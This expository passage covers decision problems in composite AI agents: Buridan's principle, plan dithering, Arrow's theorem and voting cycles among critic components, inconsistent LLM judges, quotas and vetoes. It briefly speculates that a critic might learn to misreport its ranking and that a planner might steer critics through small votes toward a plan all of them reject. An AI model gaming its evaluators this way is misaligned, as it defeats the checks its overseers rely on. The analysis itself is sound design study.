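An agent might also fail to choose at all. In a puzzle named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass stands midway between two equal bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, treats the puzzle mathematically. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, the ass starts at position x, and A_t(x) is its position after time t. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that a physical mechanism is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in x makes only a small change in A_t(x). A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. So for every t, however large, there is a range of starting points from which the ass has not yet reached either bale.

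Lamport's general principle is that nothing can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input with a continuous range of values. Adding a rule such as "if undecided, stop" doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then has to decide whether it is undecided. Random noise makes it hard to starve Buridan's ass on purpose, but the ass could still starve by accident, because noise is as likely to push it into indecision as out of it.

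The principle affects computer hardware. A processor must determine before its next instruction whether an outside device has sent a signal. If it reads the signal while it is changing, it may get a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which some circuits treat as 0 and others as 1. Designers cannot remove this risk, but in a well-designed circuit the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short extra wait makes it negligible.

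Buridan's principle does not apply to most steps inside a digital computer, because their inputs are already discrete. A program that compares two stored scores finishes in a fixed number of steps, and a tie-breaking rule handles equal scores. The principle therefore gives no reason to expect an agent built from language models to stall between two equally good plans. It does apply when the machine digitises a sensor reading or receives an outside signal at an arbitrary moment. Even then, Lamport concludes only that a decision may occasionally take much longer than expected.

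Digital agents have a different problem with near-ties. An agent that picks the higher-scoring option afresh at every step may keep reversing its choice, because a tiny change in either score can change which is higher. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes this as "tie-break thrash" in a route planner. When two ways round an obstacle are almost equally long, rounding errors or the order of items in a queue can flip the first step from left to right and back, even though nothing in the world has changed. The paper proposes a fixed rule for exact ties, combined with a margin by which a new direction must beat the current one. A safety risk, a large gain or a new observation can override the margin.

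### Reasonable updating or dithering?

The number of times an agent switches plans cannot show whether it is dithering or learning. For example, an agent that has worked on a plan for five hours and has five to go should switch to a plan it expects to take four, as long as switching takes less than an hour. The five hours already spent matter only because they reduced the work remaining on the first plan.

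Suppose every plan takes ten hours but looks like four until the agent is halfway through and discovers the difficulties. At each halfway point, the agent compares the five hours left with the four that another plan seems to need, and switches, so it never finishes. It dithers even though each switch is correct given its estimates, because it knows the problems of its current plan but not those of the alternative. Having several alternatives makes this worse, because the one that looks best is often the one whose duration the agent has most underestimated.

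The mistake would show up in the agent's own record. If its estimates were right on average, the expected time remaining would fall over a run of switches, because the agent switches only to plans that look shorter and works in between. Here the expected time remaining goes from five hours to four and, five hours later, is back at five. An agent with such a record should add hours to its estimates for untried plans or require a larger advantage before switching. The same record can also appear without any error by the agent if the environment keeps breaking its plans, as when holes in Tileworld vanish before any agent could reach them.

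Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out the best policy for an agent whose plan breaks partway through. The agent can repair the plan, make a new one or give up the goal. Repair takes more effort when the damage reaches a larger share of the remaining actions, either directly or because they depend on a broken step. Making a new plan takes a fixed amount of effort but usually changes more actions, and each change may inconvenience people or other agents who rely on the old plan. If a new plan is still worth making, the best policy is generally to repair damage below some threshold and replan above it.

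In Tewari's illustrative example, 30 actions remain and making a new plan carries a penalty of 3 units. If nobody relies on the old plan, repairing it is better than replacing it when the damage affects less than about 32% of the actions. If each changed action imposes a penalty of 0.25 units on others, the threshold rises to about 65%. A randomly chosen broken action affects 15.5 actions on average if all 30 form a single chain, but only itself if they are independent.

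When replanning uses no resources and nobody relies on the plan, the best policy is to replan after every disturbance. Bratman's argument from limited thinking time weakens as planning gets faster, but the argument from other people's reliance does not. If every change uses resources or disrupts people who rely on the plan, the best policy over repeated disturbances includes a range in which the agent keeps a plan it would no longer choose from scratch, like the margin in the queue example. These results about the best policy are mathematical, and Tewari ran no experiments with working agents.

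### Plan switching in language-model agents

Few studies count how often a language-model agent drops one unfinished goal for another, so there is little direct evidence of dithering. Researchers have more often measured changes of approach and the effects of replanning.

*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and two agent systems on seven machine-learning competitions. An edit counted as a pivot if it changed the model type, data representation, objective or validation method. People pivoted in 25% of edits, OpenAI's Codex in 9% and MLEvolve, an evolutionary search system, in 58%. Both agent systems used the same underlying model, so the difference between them probably comes from how they organise the search.

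MLEvolve's pivots brought no net gain. Yan and colleagues scored each of the three edits after a pivot as +1 for an improvement and −1 for a setback. The average was +0.089 for people and −0.008 for MLEvolve. This resembles dithering, but MLEvolve keeps several branches of its search alive, so a pivot in one does not mean that it has abandoned the others. MLEvolve also never returned to an earlier approach, so it was not cycling between approaches. Codex returned to one once in all its runs, and the best human competitors did so in 9% of the versions where this was possible.

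In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues varied how often a Llama 3.3 70B agent replanned in two tasks: finding a route through a partly hidden graph and surviving in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. The agent performed best when it replanned at intermediate intervals, and worse when it planned at every step or never. In the graph task, the agent that planned at every step was also the most likely to return to the node it had left two steps before. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning with imperfect plans causes backtracking and "subgoal oscillation", though longer prompts may also have hurt performance.

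When told to plan only when necessary, the model often planned at every step or not at all. Training worked better. After training on examples and then reinforcement learning, a model with 8 billion parameters slightly outscored a 70-billion-parameter model without this training in Crafter, using 85% fewer tokens.

The best interval between plan updates varies by task. In *PilotRL* (2025), an agent that updated its plan at every step in BabyAI, a set of simple grid-world tasks, succeeded more often and took shorter routes than one that updated every five steps. However, the agent was trained with updates at every step, which may have favoured that interval.

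*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that planned all the way to the goal by guessing hidden facts with agents that planned only as far as they could see. Both kinds solved similar shares of the tasks, but the short-range planners had fewer failed attempts in most settings. In a navigation task, the long-range planners needed about 40% fewer model calls when they had useful statistics about the layout, but saved little without them.

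Agents may also replan because they have learned something. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents revised their plans after exploring a website. The share of steps in their written plans that perfectly matched human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed significantly more subgoals.

Related papers study switching within a single chain of reasoning. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) finds that reasoning models change their line of thought more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and calls the premature abandonment of promising lines "underthinking". *SteadyThought* (2026) reports that models often find a line early on that could lead to the right answer, then switch many more times. But harder problems produce both more switching and more errors, so the correlation alone doesn't show that switching causes the errors. *SmartSwitch* (2025) treats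 only hasty and frequent switching as a fault, since a model also has to be able to abandon unpromising lines of thought.

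## Preference cycles and contradictory judgments when components vote

A voting panel can keep switching plans even when neither the facts nor any component's opinion has changed, whereas an agent usually dithers because something changes, such as its evidence, queues or estimates. This can happen with the online shop's three critics. The speed critic ranks the plans A, B, C, the safety critic B, C, A, and the simplicity critic C, A, B, so majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

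### Going round the cycle

Suppose the agent keeps a current plan, lets the planner propose any other plan, and switches whenever at least two critics prefer the proposed plan. If it starts with A, the safety and simplicity critics vote to replace A with C. The speed and safety critics then replace C with B, and the speed and simplicity critics replace B with A. After three votes the agent is back to A, and since the critics' rankings haven't changed, the cycle can repeat.

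Each critic is in the majority in two of the three votes each time the cycle repeats, so a log of the run would show a series of well-supported decisions. More accurate critics would not end the cycle, because each critic is already right by its own standard. Discussion would end it only if it changed a critic's ranking.

A fixed agenda of two votes ends the cycle, but the plan left out of the first vote always wins, so whatever sets the order of the votes chooses the plan. In a composite agent, the planner may set this order, or it may simply be the order in which a model wrote down its proposals.

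Splitting the work among parallel calls has the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses these rankings to illustrate a "divide and conquer" procedure, which picks winners from smaller sets and then chooses among the winners. If one call compares A with B and another compares B with C, the finalists are A and B, and A wins. If the calls instead compare A with C and B with C, the finalists are C and B, and B wins.

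A rule against returning to a rejected plan also stops the loop. Starting from A, the agent moves to C, then to B, and then has no plans left to try. It builds B, although two of its three critics prefer A. No stopping rule can avoid this problem, because whichever plan the agent ends on, a majority of critics prefers another.

### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer voting rule cannot guarantee that the critics' rankings will combine into one sensible ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least two voters and at least three options, no rule can meet a particular set of five conditions at once. The conditions amount to the following demands on a composite agent.

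| Arrow's condition | Demand on the agent |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every combination of rankings the critics might submit. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties. |
| Weak Pareto | If every critic prefers A to B, the agent ranks A above B. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the agent ranks A against B depends only on how each critic ranks those two, and not on where any critic puts C. |
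| Non-dictatorship | No single critic gets its way on every pair whatever the others prefer. |

Majority voting on pairs meets all of these except the second.

In the proof, a group of critics is decisive if the agent ranks one plan above another whenever every member of the group does, whatever the other critics prefer. The weak Pareto condition makes the whole panel decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more critics contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive critic, which is a dictator.

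Splitting a decisive group into two parts shows why it shrinks. Suppose the first part ranks the plans A, B, C, the second part ranks them B, C, A, and any critics outside the group rank them C, A, B. Everyone in the group prefers B to C, so the agent ranks B above C. If the agent also ranks B above A, the second part prevails over everyone else, because only the second part prefers B to A. If it does not, the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and transitivity puts A above C. Only the first part prefers A to C, so the first part prevails over everyone else.

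One such victory makes a group decisive on every pair. Suppose the agent ranked A above C when the speed critic preferred A to C and all the other critics preferred C to A. Take any rankings in which the speed critic prefers A to B, and move C between A and B in its ranking and to the top of everyone else's. The agent ranks A above C, as before, and C above B, because all the critics now agree on that. By transitivity it ranks A above B. By independence, moving C cannot affect how the agent ranks A against B, so it also ranked A above B before the move. Similar rearrangements cover the other pairs.

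The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that the theorem also covers a single decision maker who ranks the options by several criteria and tries to combine the rankings. Merging the three critics into one prompt that lists three standards therefore does not remove the problem.

### Which condition to give up

Arrow had citizens in mind, and some of his conditions matter less for software. It isn't unjust for one critic to be a dictator. The main objection is that the agent runs two other critics but uses their opinions, at most, to break ties.

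The weak Pareto condition is harder to give up. An agent that drops it could follow a ranking its designer fixed in advance, but then it would not need critics. One good reason to distrust unanimity is that critics can agree on incompatible grounds. The speed critic might favour keeping search results in memory because it predicts that the stored copies will answer nearly every search, while the safety critic favours the same plan because it predicts that the agent will hardly ever use them. At least one prediction is wrong, so the agreement is weak evidence that the plan is good.

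Relaxing the first condition, unrestricted domain, is more promising, because many combinations of rankings produce no cycle. If two of three critics submit the same ranking, for example, that becomes the majority ranking. The best-known cycle-free case is *single-peaked* preferences, in which the options lie along a line and each voter ranks them lower the further they are from its favourite in either direction. Suppose the critics are deciding only how long the shop keeps search results, and the options are 10, 75 and 300 seconds. The speed critic prefers longer times, the safety critic prefers shorter ones, and the simplicity critic prefers 75 seconds, then 10, then 300. The 75-second option beats each of the others by two votes to one. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting never cycles, and the median voter's favourite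 wins.

Amartya Sen found a weaker condition that is also sufficient to prevent cycles. Among any three options, there must be one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. In the shop, each plan comes first once, second once and last once, so the condition fails. A program could test for the condition before counting the votes, but it would still need a second rule for panels that fail.

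The requirement of a social ordering can also be relaxed. Arrow argued for an ordering because it makes the choice independent of the path taken to it. Transitive strict preferences are enough for that, even if ties are not transitive. But Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if Arrow's other conditions still hold, every rule that meets this weaker requirement lets some group of voters decide jointly and gives each of its members a veto. A quota above a simple majority can also prevent cycles, but it leaves some pairs undecided.

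The remaining condition is independence. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, discuss how to train AI models on the judgments of people who disagree. They conclude that a method based only on rankings has to weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Most of the familiar voting rules for three or more options weaken it. One is the *Borda count*, which gives each option points for its position in each ranking and adds them up. It cannot produce a cycle because it ranks the options by their totals. But in the shop example, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third, A, B and C all get six points, so the agent still needs a tie-break.

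Giving up independence also lets losing options affect the result. Suppose plan C is no longer available, and A wins because two critics prefer it to B. The planner then adds D and E, two inferior versions of B.

| Critic | First (4 points) | Second (3) | Third (2) | Fourth (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | D | E |
| Simplicity | A | B | D | E |
| Safety | B | D | E | A |

Plan A gets nine points and plan B gets ten, so B now wins, although no component has changed its ranking of A and B and none prefers D or E to B. This matters for agents whose planner is a language model, because the model can easily produce several variants of one idea and only one of another.

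The same table shows how a critic could gain by misreporting its ranking. If the speed critic ranks B last instead of second, B drops to eight points and A wins. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that every voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting if it accepts all rankings, always produces a single winner, lets at least three options win and doesn't let one voter always decide the outcome. A critic that only reports faults has no reason to misreport, but one trained to get its preferred plan adopted might learn to do so.

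Different rules that weaken independence can also disagree with each other, especially when there is a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, in which majorities of 12, 13 and 15 form a cycle. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest majority, picks B. The choice of rule can therefore determine which plan wins, and the designer usually makes that choice before seeing any of the plans.

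Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which don't show how strongly a critic prefers one plan to another. If the critics give scores instead, and a seven from the speed critic means as much as a seven from the safety critic, the agent can add the scores and always get a consistent ranking. The difficulty is making the scores comparable.

### Plans that differ in several ways

Single-peaked preferences do little to prevent cycles once the plans differ in more than one respect. Suppose a plan for the search page sets how many seconds the page keeps results and how many results it shows. The safety critic's ideal is 10 seconds and 10 results, the speed critic's is 20 seconds and 10 results, and the simplicity critic's is the current 10 seconds and 20 results. Each critic prefers whichever plan is closer to its ideal, measured in a straight line on a graph of the two settings.

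The planner starts with a compromise, (13, 13), and proposes four changes. The table gives each plan's distance from the three ideals.

| Plan (seconds, results) | Safety | Speed | Simplicity | Critics who voted for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (13, 13) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Starting plan |
| (16, 16) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Speed, simplicity |
| (16, 5) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | Safety, speed |
| (5, 5) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | Safety, simplicity |
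| (24, 24) | 19.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | Speed, simplicity |

A majority supports each change, yet all three critics think the last plan is much worse than the first. The weak Pareto condition only prevents the panel from replacing a plan with a unanimously less preferred one in a single vote, so a series of votes can still lead to that result.

Suppose the options are points in a space of two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers points closer to its ideal. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if every option loses to some other option in a majority vote, then a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other, however far away. With three voters, every option loses to another whenever the voters' ideals form a triangle. If the ideals lie on a line, the middle one wins, as in Black's theorem.

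McKelvey's theorem guarantees that a path exists, but a run will not necessarily follow it. Most of the plans that can defeat a remote plan lie closer to the centre, so a planner that proposed changes at random would tend to drift back. The danger comes from a planner that chooses its proposals by predicting how the critics will vote. A planner trained to get plans approved might learn to do this, and a separate vote on each small change would give it the opportunity. A final vote between the finished plan and the original would catch the worst cases. For example, the panel above would unanimously reject (24, 24).

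### How often cycles should occur

The chance of a cycle depends on how the critics' rankings are related. The usual baseline treats all rankings as equally likely and each critic's ranking as independent of the others. There are six ways to rank three options, so three critics can submit 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each of these three statements needs at least two votes, or six in all. A consistent critic can agree with at most two of the statements, so all three critics must agree with exactly two, and each must reject a different one. This happens only when the three rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, which can be distributed among the critics in six ways. Six more combinations produce the reverse cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 1 in 18.

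With three options, adding random voters raises the share of cases in which no option beats all the others to only about 8.8%. Adding options raises it much more. In simulations with 25 random voters, it rose from 8.4% with three options to 47.5% with ten.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a cycle somewhere among the options becomes almost certain as their number grows. For at least three voters with random rankings and n options, the probability of a cycle is at least

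1 − c₁·e^(−c₂·n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A simple argument for three critics shows where the exponential comes from. Divide the options into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that none of them does is (17/18) raised to the number of groups. With 30 options, there is at least a 43% chance of a cycle, and with 120 options at least a 90% chance. The true figures are higher, because this count ignores all the overlapping groups.

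The theorem also covers some rankings that are not uniformly random. In the Luce model, each option has a weight, and better options have larger weights. A voter picks its first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later choice from the remaining options in the same way, so better options tend to rank higher. The theorem still holds if the weights stay between two positive limits that don't depend on the number of options.

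A cycle does not always prevent a clear choice. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three options form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so a panel that has to pick one plan can ignore the cycle. They show that an overall winner also becomes rare as the number of options grows, but much more slowly. With three voters and n options, the probability of an overall winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many options. They also prove that, if there are no ties, any cycle includes three options that themselves form a cycle, so a program can detect cycles by checking only groups of three.

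These assumptions exaggerate the risk for most panels. The limits on the weights prevent any plan from being overwhelmingly better than the rest, but real lists often contain one good plan and several poor ones. The theorem also requires voters to draw their rankings independently. Critics that are copies of the same model, reading the same plan, will often agree, whether for good or bad reasons, and agreement prevents cycles.

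Majority cycles can be much rarer in human elections than in the random baseline. They occurred in 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests derived from ranked ballots in real elections. Cycles are more common in small groups, which are closer in size to a panel of AI critics. Among non-political polls on an online voting service, 17% of those with at least 10 votes had a cycle, compared with only 1.2% of those with at least 300.

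However, designers often give critics conflicting standards on purpose, because diverse judgments are the reason for having several critics. This diversity makes cycles possible, and conflicting standards may make them more likely than if the critics ranked options at random. If speed, safety and simplicity conflict as they do in the shop example, the panel cycles every time.

### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

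A panel's judgments can also contradict each other when its members aren't ranking options. Suppose three verifiers vote on whether to accept plan A, which is acceptable if and only if it makes the page fast enough and keeps prices fresh enough.

| Verifier | Fast enough? | Fresh enough? | Accept plan A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
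| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each verifier applies the rule correctly, but a majority finds that the plan meets each condition while a majority also votes to reject it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for a court of three judges deciding whether a defendant had broken a contract. Its general form is called the *discursive dilemma*. Condorcet's paradox has the same structure. A consistent critic cannot judge that A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A, but a majority can support each of these judgments.

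Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Their theorem applies when a panel has to judge two statements and their conjunction, as here. No rule can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, always produce complete and consistent collective judgments, and treat all members and all statements alike.

The table above is enough to prove this for three verifiers. If the rule treats all verifiers alike and all statements alike, only the number of supporters can matter, and the same number must suffice for every statement and its denial. Two verifiers support "fast enough", two support "fresh enough" and two support "reject". If two supporters are enough, the panel adopts all three statements and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the panel has to adopt the opposite of each, including "not fast enough" and "accept",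 which again contradict each other.

Two common procedures avoid this contradiction. A *premise-based* procedure has the components vote on each condition and derives the verdict from the results, so it accepts plan A. It doesn't treat all statements equally, because the vote on the verdict no longer counts. A *conclusion-based* procedure has the components vote only on the verdict, so it rejects plan A. The group then has no collective judgment on the conditions that could contradict the verdict.

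Which is more accurate depends on whether the plan is good. Suppose each verifier judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The table shows how often a panel of three reaches the right verdict.

| The plan meets | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 80% | 70% |
| One condition | 91% | 93% |
| Neither condition | 98.9% | 99.5% |

The premise-based procedure is better at recognising good plans because it corrects errors on each condition separately. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a single mistake about either condition makes a verifier reject a good plan. The difference grows with the number of conditions. With five, the premise-based panel accepts a good plan 58% of the time and the conclusion-based panel 25%. If a bad plan would be much more harmful than a delay, an agent might still choose the conclusion-based procedure,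 because it is slightly less likely to accept a bad plan.

The procedures also give the planner different feedback. A conclusion-based rejection can occur even when a majority of the panel judges each condition to be met. The planner then has no failed condition to repair, and the loop can continue without direction. A premise-based rejection always identifies at least one failed condition.

But premise-based voting can override a unanimous panel. Suppose a plan must meet three conditions, and each of three verifiers finds that it fails a different one. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the agent accepts a plan that all three verifiers would reject. The result also depends on how the designer divides the question. If the three conditions were combined into a single item, "fit for release", the same verifiers would reject the plan unanimously. Premise-based voting works best when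 the conditions are separate matters that each verifier can check on its own, and when errors on one are largely independent of errors on the others.

### Cycles in language-model judges

The theorems about voting assume that each voter ranks the options consistently, but language models do not always do so. Researchers have tested this with *judges*, models that compare two answers and choose the better one. The cycles in these experiments occur within a single judge, so they are not examples of Condorcet's paradox.

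Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four models to compare summaries of 30 news articles. Each article had eight summaries, which makes 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the groups formed a cycle, depending on the judge, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. But between 33% and 50% of the articles had at least one cycle. The highest share was 67%, when Llama 3.1 70B judged fluency.

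The two sets of figures are compatible because each article has 56 groups that could form a cycle. If cycles occurred independently at Llama's rate of 0.8%, about 36% of the articles would have at least one, close to the 33% that Gupta and Kumar found. At Mistral Small's rate of 4.1%, about 90% would have at least one, but only half did. Mistral Small's cycles were concentrated in a few articles, and in the worst of them 17 of the 56 groups formed a cycle. Occasional cycles are therefore likely when an agent compares eight candidate plans in pairs, even if its judge looks consistent on average.

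Cycles seem most common when the options are nearly equal. Almost all the summaries were fluent, so the judges had little basis for preferring one over another, and fluency was one of the two criteria with the largest share of affected articles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar pattern when they gave groups of three models a varied set of instructions and compared their answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive for 4.0% of the instructions when the models clearly differed in quality and for 8.5% when all three were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% for every group, not far from what coin flipping would produce.

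Part of the cause is *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, this bias affected at least one of the three comparisons for more than 96% of the instructions. If a judge always prefers the first answer, the order of the answers alone can create a cycle. Xu and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Compared with a random order, this reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, but it could make them slightly more common for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge.

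Some cycles remained even where the order of the answers made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge compares answers by shifting, unstated criteria. It might prefer one answer for its accuracy, a second for its clarity and a third for its detail, which would make a single judge behave like the shop's panel. Their hypothesis fits Arrow's theorem, which applies to several criteria within one component as well as to several components. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity. A checklist of criteria reduced non-transitivity slightly.

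Some reported rates look far worse because they measure something else. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba. This is the share of answers that belong to a cluster in which a chain of preferences leads from any answer to any other. One odd verdict can create a large cluster. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, all seven belong to the cluster, although only 5 of the 35 groups of three form a cycle. In the same paper, removing the verdicts responsible for cycles from a smaller judge's training data lowered its rate from 64.28% to 50.50%.

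An agent can prevent cycles within a component by asking it to rank all the plans or give each one a numerical score, instead of asking for a series of comparisons. This does not prevent cycles among components, which can occur even when each component's ranking is consistent, as with the shop's critics.

None of these three studies had its judges vote, so their results give little evidence of how often a panel would produce cycles. Voting could make cycles rarer. Suppose the judges share one true ranking of three plans and each gets any comparison wrong 10% of the time, independently. A single judge then produces a cycle 9% of the time, and a majority vote of three judges does so only 2.7% of the time. Voting has no effect if the judges all make the same mistakes, and if they apply different standards, the majority vote may produce a cycle even though no individual judge does.

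A test could distinguish the causes of preference cycles by having every component compare every pair of plans, in both orders and more than once, and then counting cycles separately for each component and for the majority. Cycles found only in the majority's preferences would be Condorcet's paradox, while cycles that disappeared as more components were added would suggest random error.

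## Quotas and vetoes: preventing cycles at the risk of deadlock

In the online shop, two of the three critics will vote to replace the current plan, whichever plan it is. If a change needed all three votes, the agent would never switch, because at least one critic disagrees with the others about every pair of plans. Raising the quota therefore makes cycles harder to form, but it also reduces the number of critics needed to block a change. The right balance depends on whether the components have different goals or share a goal and sometimes make mistakes.

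### How high a quota has to be

Suppose a panel has n critics, each with a consistent ranking of the plans, and the agent replaces one plan with another only if at least q critics prefer the new one. A cycle of m plans needs m successful votes. At most n − q critics fail to support each change, so at most m(n − q) critics fail to support at least one of them. If m(n − q) is less than n, at least one critic supports every change in the cycle. That critic would have to prefer each plan to the one before it and also prefer the first plan to the last, which a consistent ranking rules out, so the cycle cannot occur.

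With n critics and a quota of q votes, a cycle of m changes is possible if m(n − q) is at least n. The critics can then split into m groups of at most n − q, with each group's ranking starting at a different point in the cycle. Each group opposes only one of the changes, so every change reaches the quota.

For a quota above half the panel but short of unanimity, the smallest number of plans that can form a cycle is therefore n/(n − q), rounded up. This is the rule's *Nakamura number*, after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, who proved a more general result in 1979. Under unanimity no cycle can form, so the Nakamura number is infinite. The table shows the trade-off between cycles and deadlock for five critics.

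| Quota | Nakamura number | Cycles are impossible with | Critics needed to block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 plans | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 5 | 2 to 4 plans | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | Infinite | Any number of plans | 1 |

With five critics, a quota of four votes prevents cycles among up to four plans, but not among five. If the critics rank the plans ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD, then four of them prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, and so on, until four prefer E to A.

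To prevent cycles among m plans, the quota has to exceed (m − 1)/m of the panel, or more than two-thirds for three plans and more than nine-tenths for ten. A planner that keeps adding plans will eventually make cycles possible under any fixed quota short of unanimity, so a designer who relies on a quota also has to limit the number of plans.

Within that limit, the agent can never return to a plan it has left, so with m plans it switches at most m − 1 times. The order of proposals can affect which plan it ends with. Suppose three critics rank the plans A, B, C, a fourth ranks them C, A, B, and a fifth ranks them B, C, A. The quota is four and the current plan is C. If the planner proposes A, only three critics support it and the proposal fails. If the planner proposes B first and then A, each change gets four votes and the agent ends with A.

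A high quota also leaves many pairs of plans undecided. If each of five critics is equally likely to prefer either of two plans, a quota of three always produces a decision, a quota of four does so 37.5% of the time, and unanimity does so only 6.25% of the time. An agent without a current plan to fall back on may therefore never start.

### One veto is enough

Giving one critic a veto prevents cycles without requiring unanimity. Every change must have that critic's support, so the critic ranks each new plan above the one before, and the agent can never return to an earlier plan.

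Suppose the shop's agent needs two votes out of three to change plans, and the safety critic has a veto. Starting from plan A, the safety and simplicity critics approve a change to C, and then the safety and speed critics approve a change to B. The speed and simplicity critics then vote to return to A, but the safety critic vetoes the change. The agent therefore settles on B, the plan the safety critic ranks highest, even though a direct change from A to B would have failed because the other two critics prefer A. If the speed critic had the veto instead, the agent would settle on A, and if the simplicity critic had it, the agent would settle on C.

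A panel in which no critic has a veto can't rule out cycles. For each critic, some group can approve a change without it, and on a panel of n critics, these n groups are enough to build a cycle of n plans.

Vetoes also arise when a rule keeps Arrow's other conditions but only its strict preferences, not its ties, have to be transitive. Gibbard proved that there must then be a group, called an *oligarchy*, whose members get their way whenever they all agree. Each member can also stop the panel from ranking any plan above one that the member prefers. If the oligarchy has only one member, that member is a dictator. According to Weymark (2014), in *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*, Gibbard wrote the proof for a graduate seminar that Arrow, John Rawls and Amartya Sen ran in 1968–69. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein published a proof in 1972.

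The proof, like that of Arrow's theorem, uses decisive groups. Suppose two groups are decisive. Critics who belong to both rank the plans A, B, C. Those only in the first group rank them C, A, B, those only in the second rank them B, C, A, and everyone else ranks them C, B, A. Everyone in the first group ranks A above B, and everyone in the second ranks B above C, so the panel does too, and by transitivity it ranks A above C. But only the critics in both groups prefer A to C. The panel has therefore sided with the overlap against everyone else, and by the spreading argument used for Arrow's theorem, the overlap is itself decisive.

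The overlap of all the decisive groups is therefore decisive too, and this overlap is called the oligarchy. Each member of it has a veto. If the panel could overrule a member, the remaining critics would form a decisive group without it, so it would not be in the overlap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that relaxing transitivity in this way is not a promising escape from Arrow's theorem. The result is less discouraging for a composite agent, since a designer may want the safety critic to have a veto. But if the rule must treat all critics alike, the oligarchy is the whole panel, and every critic can block every change. Whether the resulting standoffs are ties or gaps in the agent's preferences matters for the later question of whether such an agent accepts avoidable losses.

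The quota of four in the earlier example gives nobody a veto. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the strict preferences it produces aren't transitive: A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C.

### Different aims and shared aims

The shop's critics disagree because they have different goals, not because any of them is wrong. Adding a second speed critic would change the result only by giving speed more weight. When components have different goals, the quota and the vetoes determine how much each goal counts. A veto makes sense for a requirement that nothing else should override, such as never showing a wrong price.

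If the components instead check whether a program gives the right output, each vote is evidence about a fact. When two of them disagree, at least one is wrong, and more votes may show which. Condorcet also proved the main theorem for this case, the *jury theorem*. It assumes an odd number of voters who choose between a right and a wrong answer, each being right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, adding voters raises the majority's chance of being right toward 1, but if p is below one half, adding voters lowers it.

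| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

Adding two voters to an odd-sized panel shows why. They can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote and both of them vote against it. When the majority is a single vote, the other original votes are tied and the remaining one is right with probability p. The new voters then correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p is above one half.

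### What each quota does to good and bad plans

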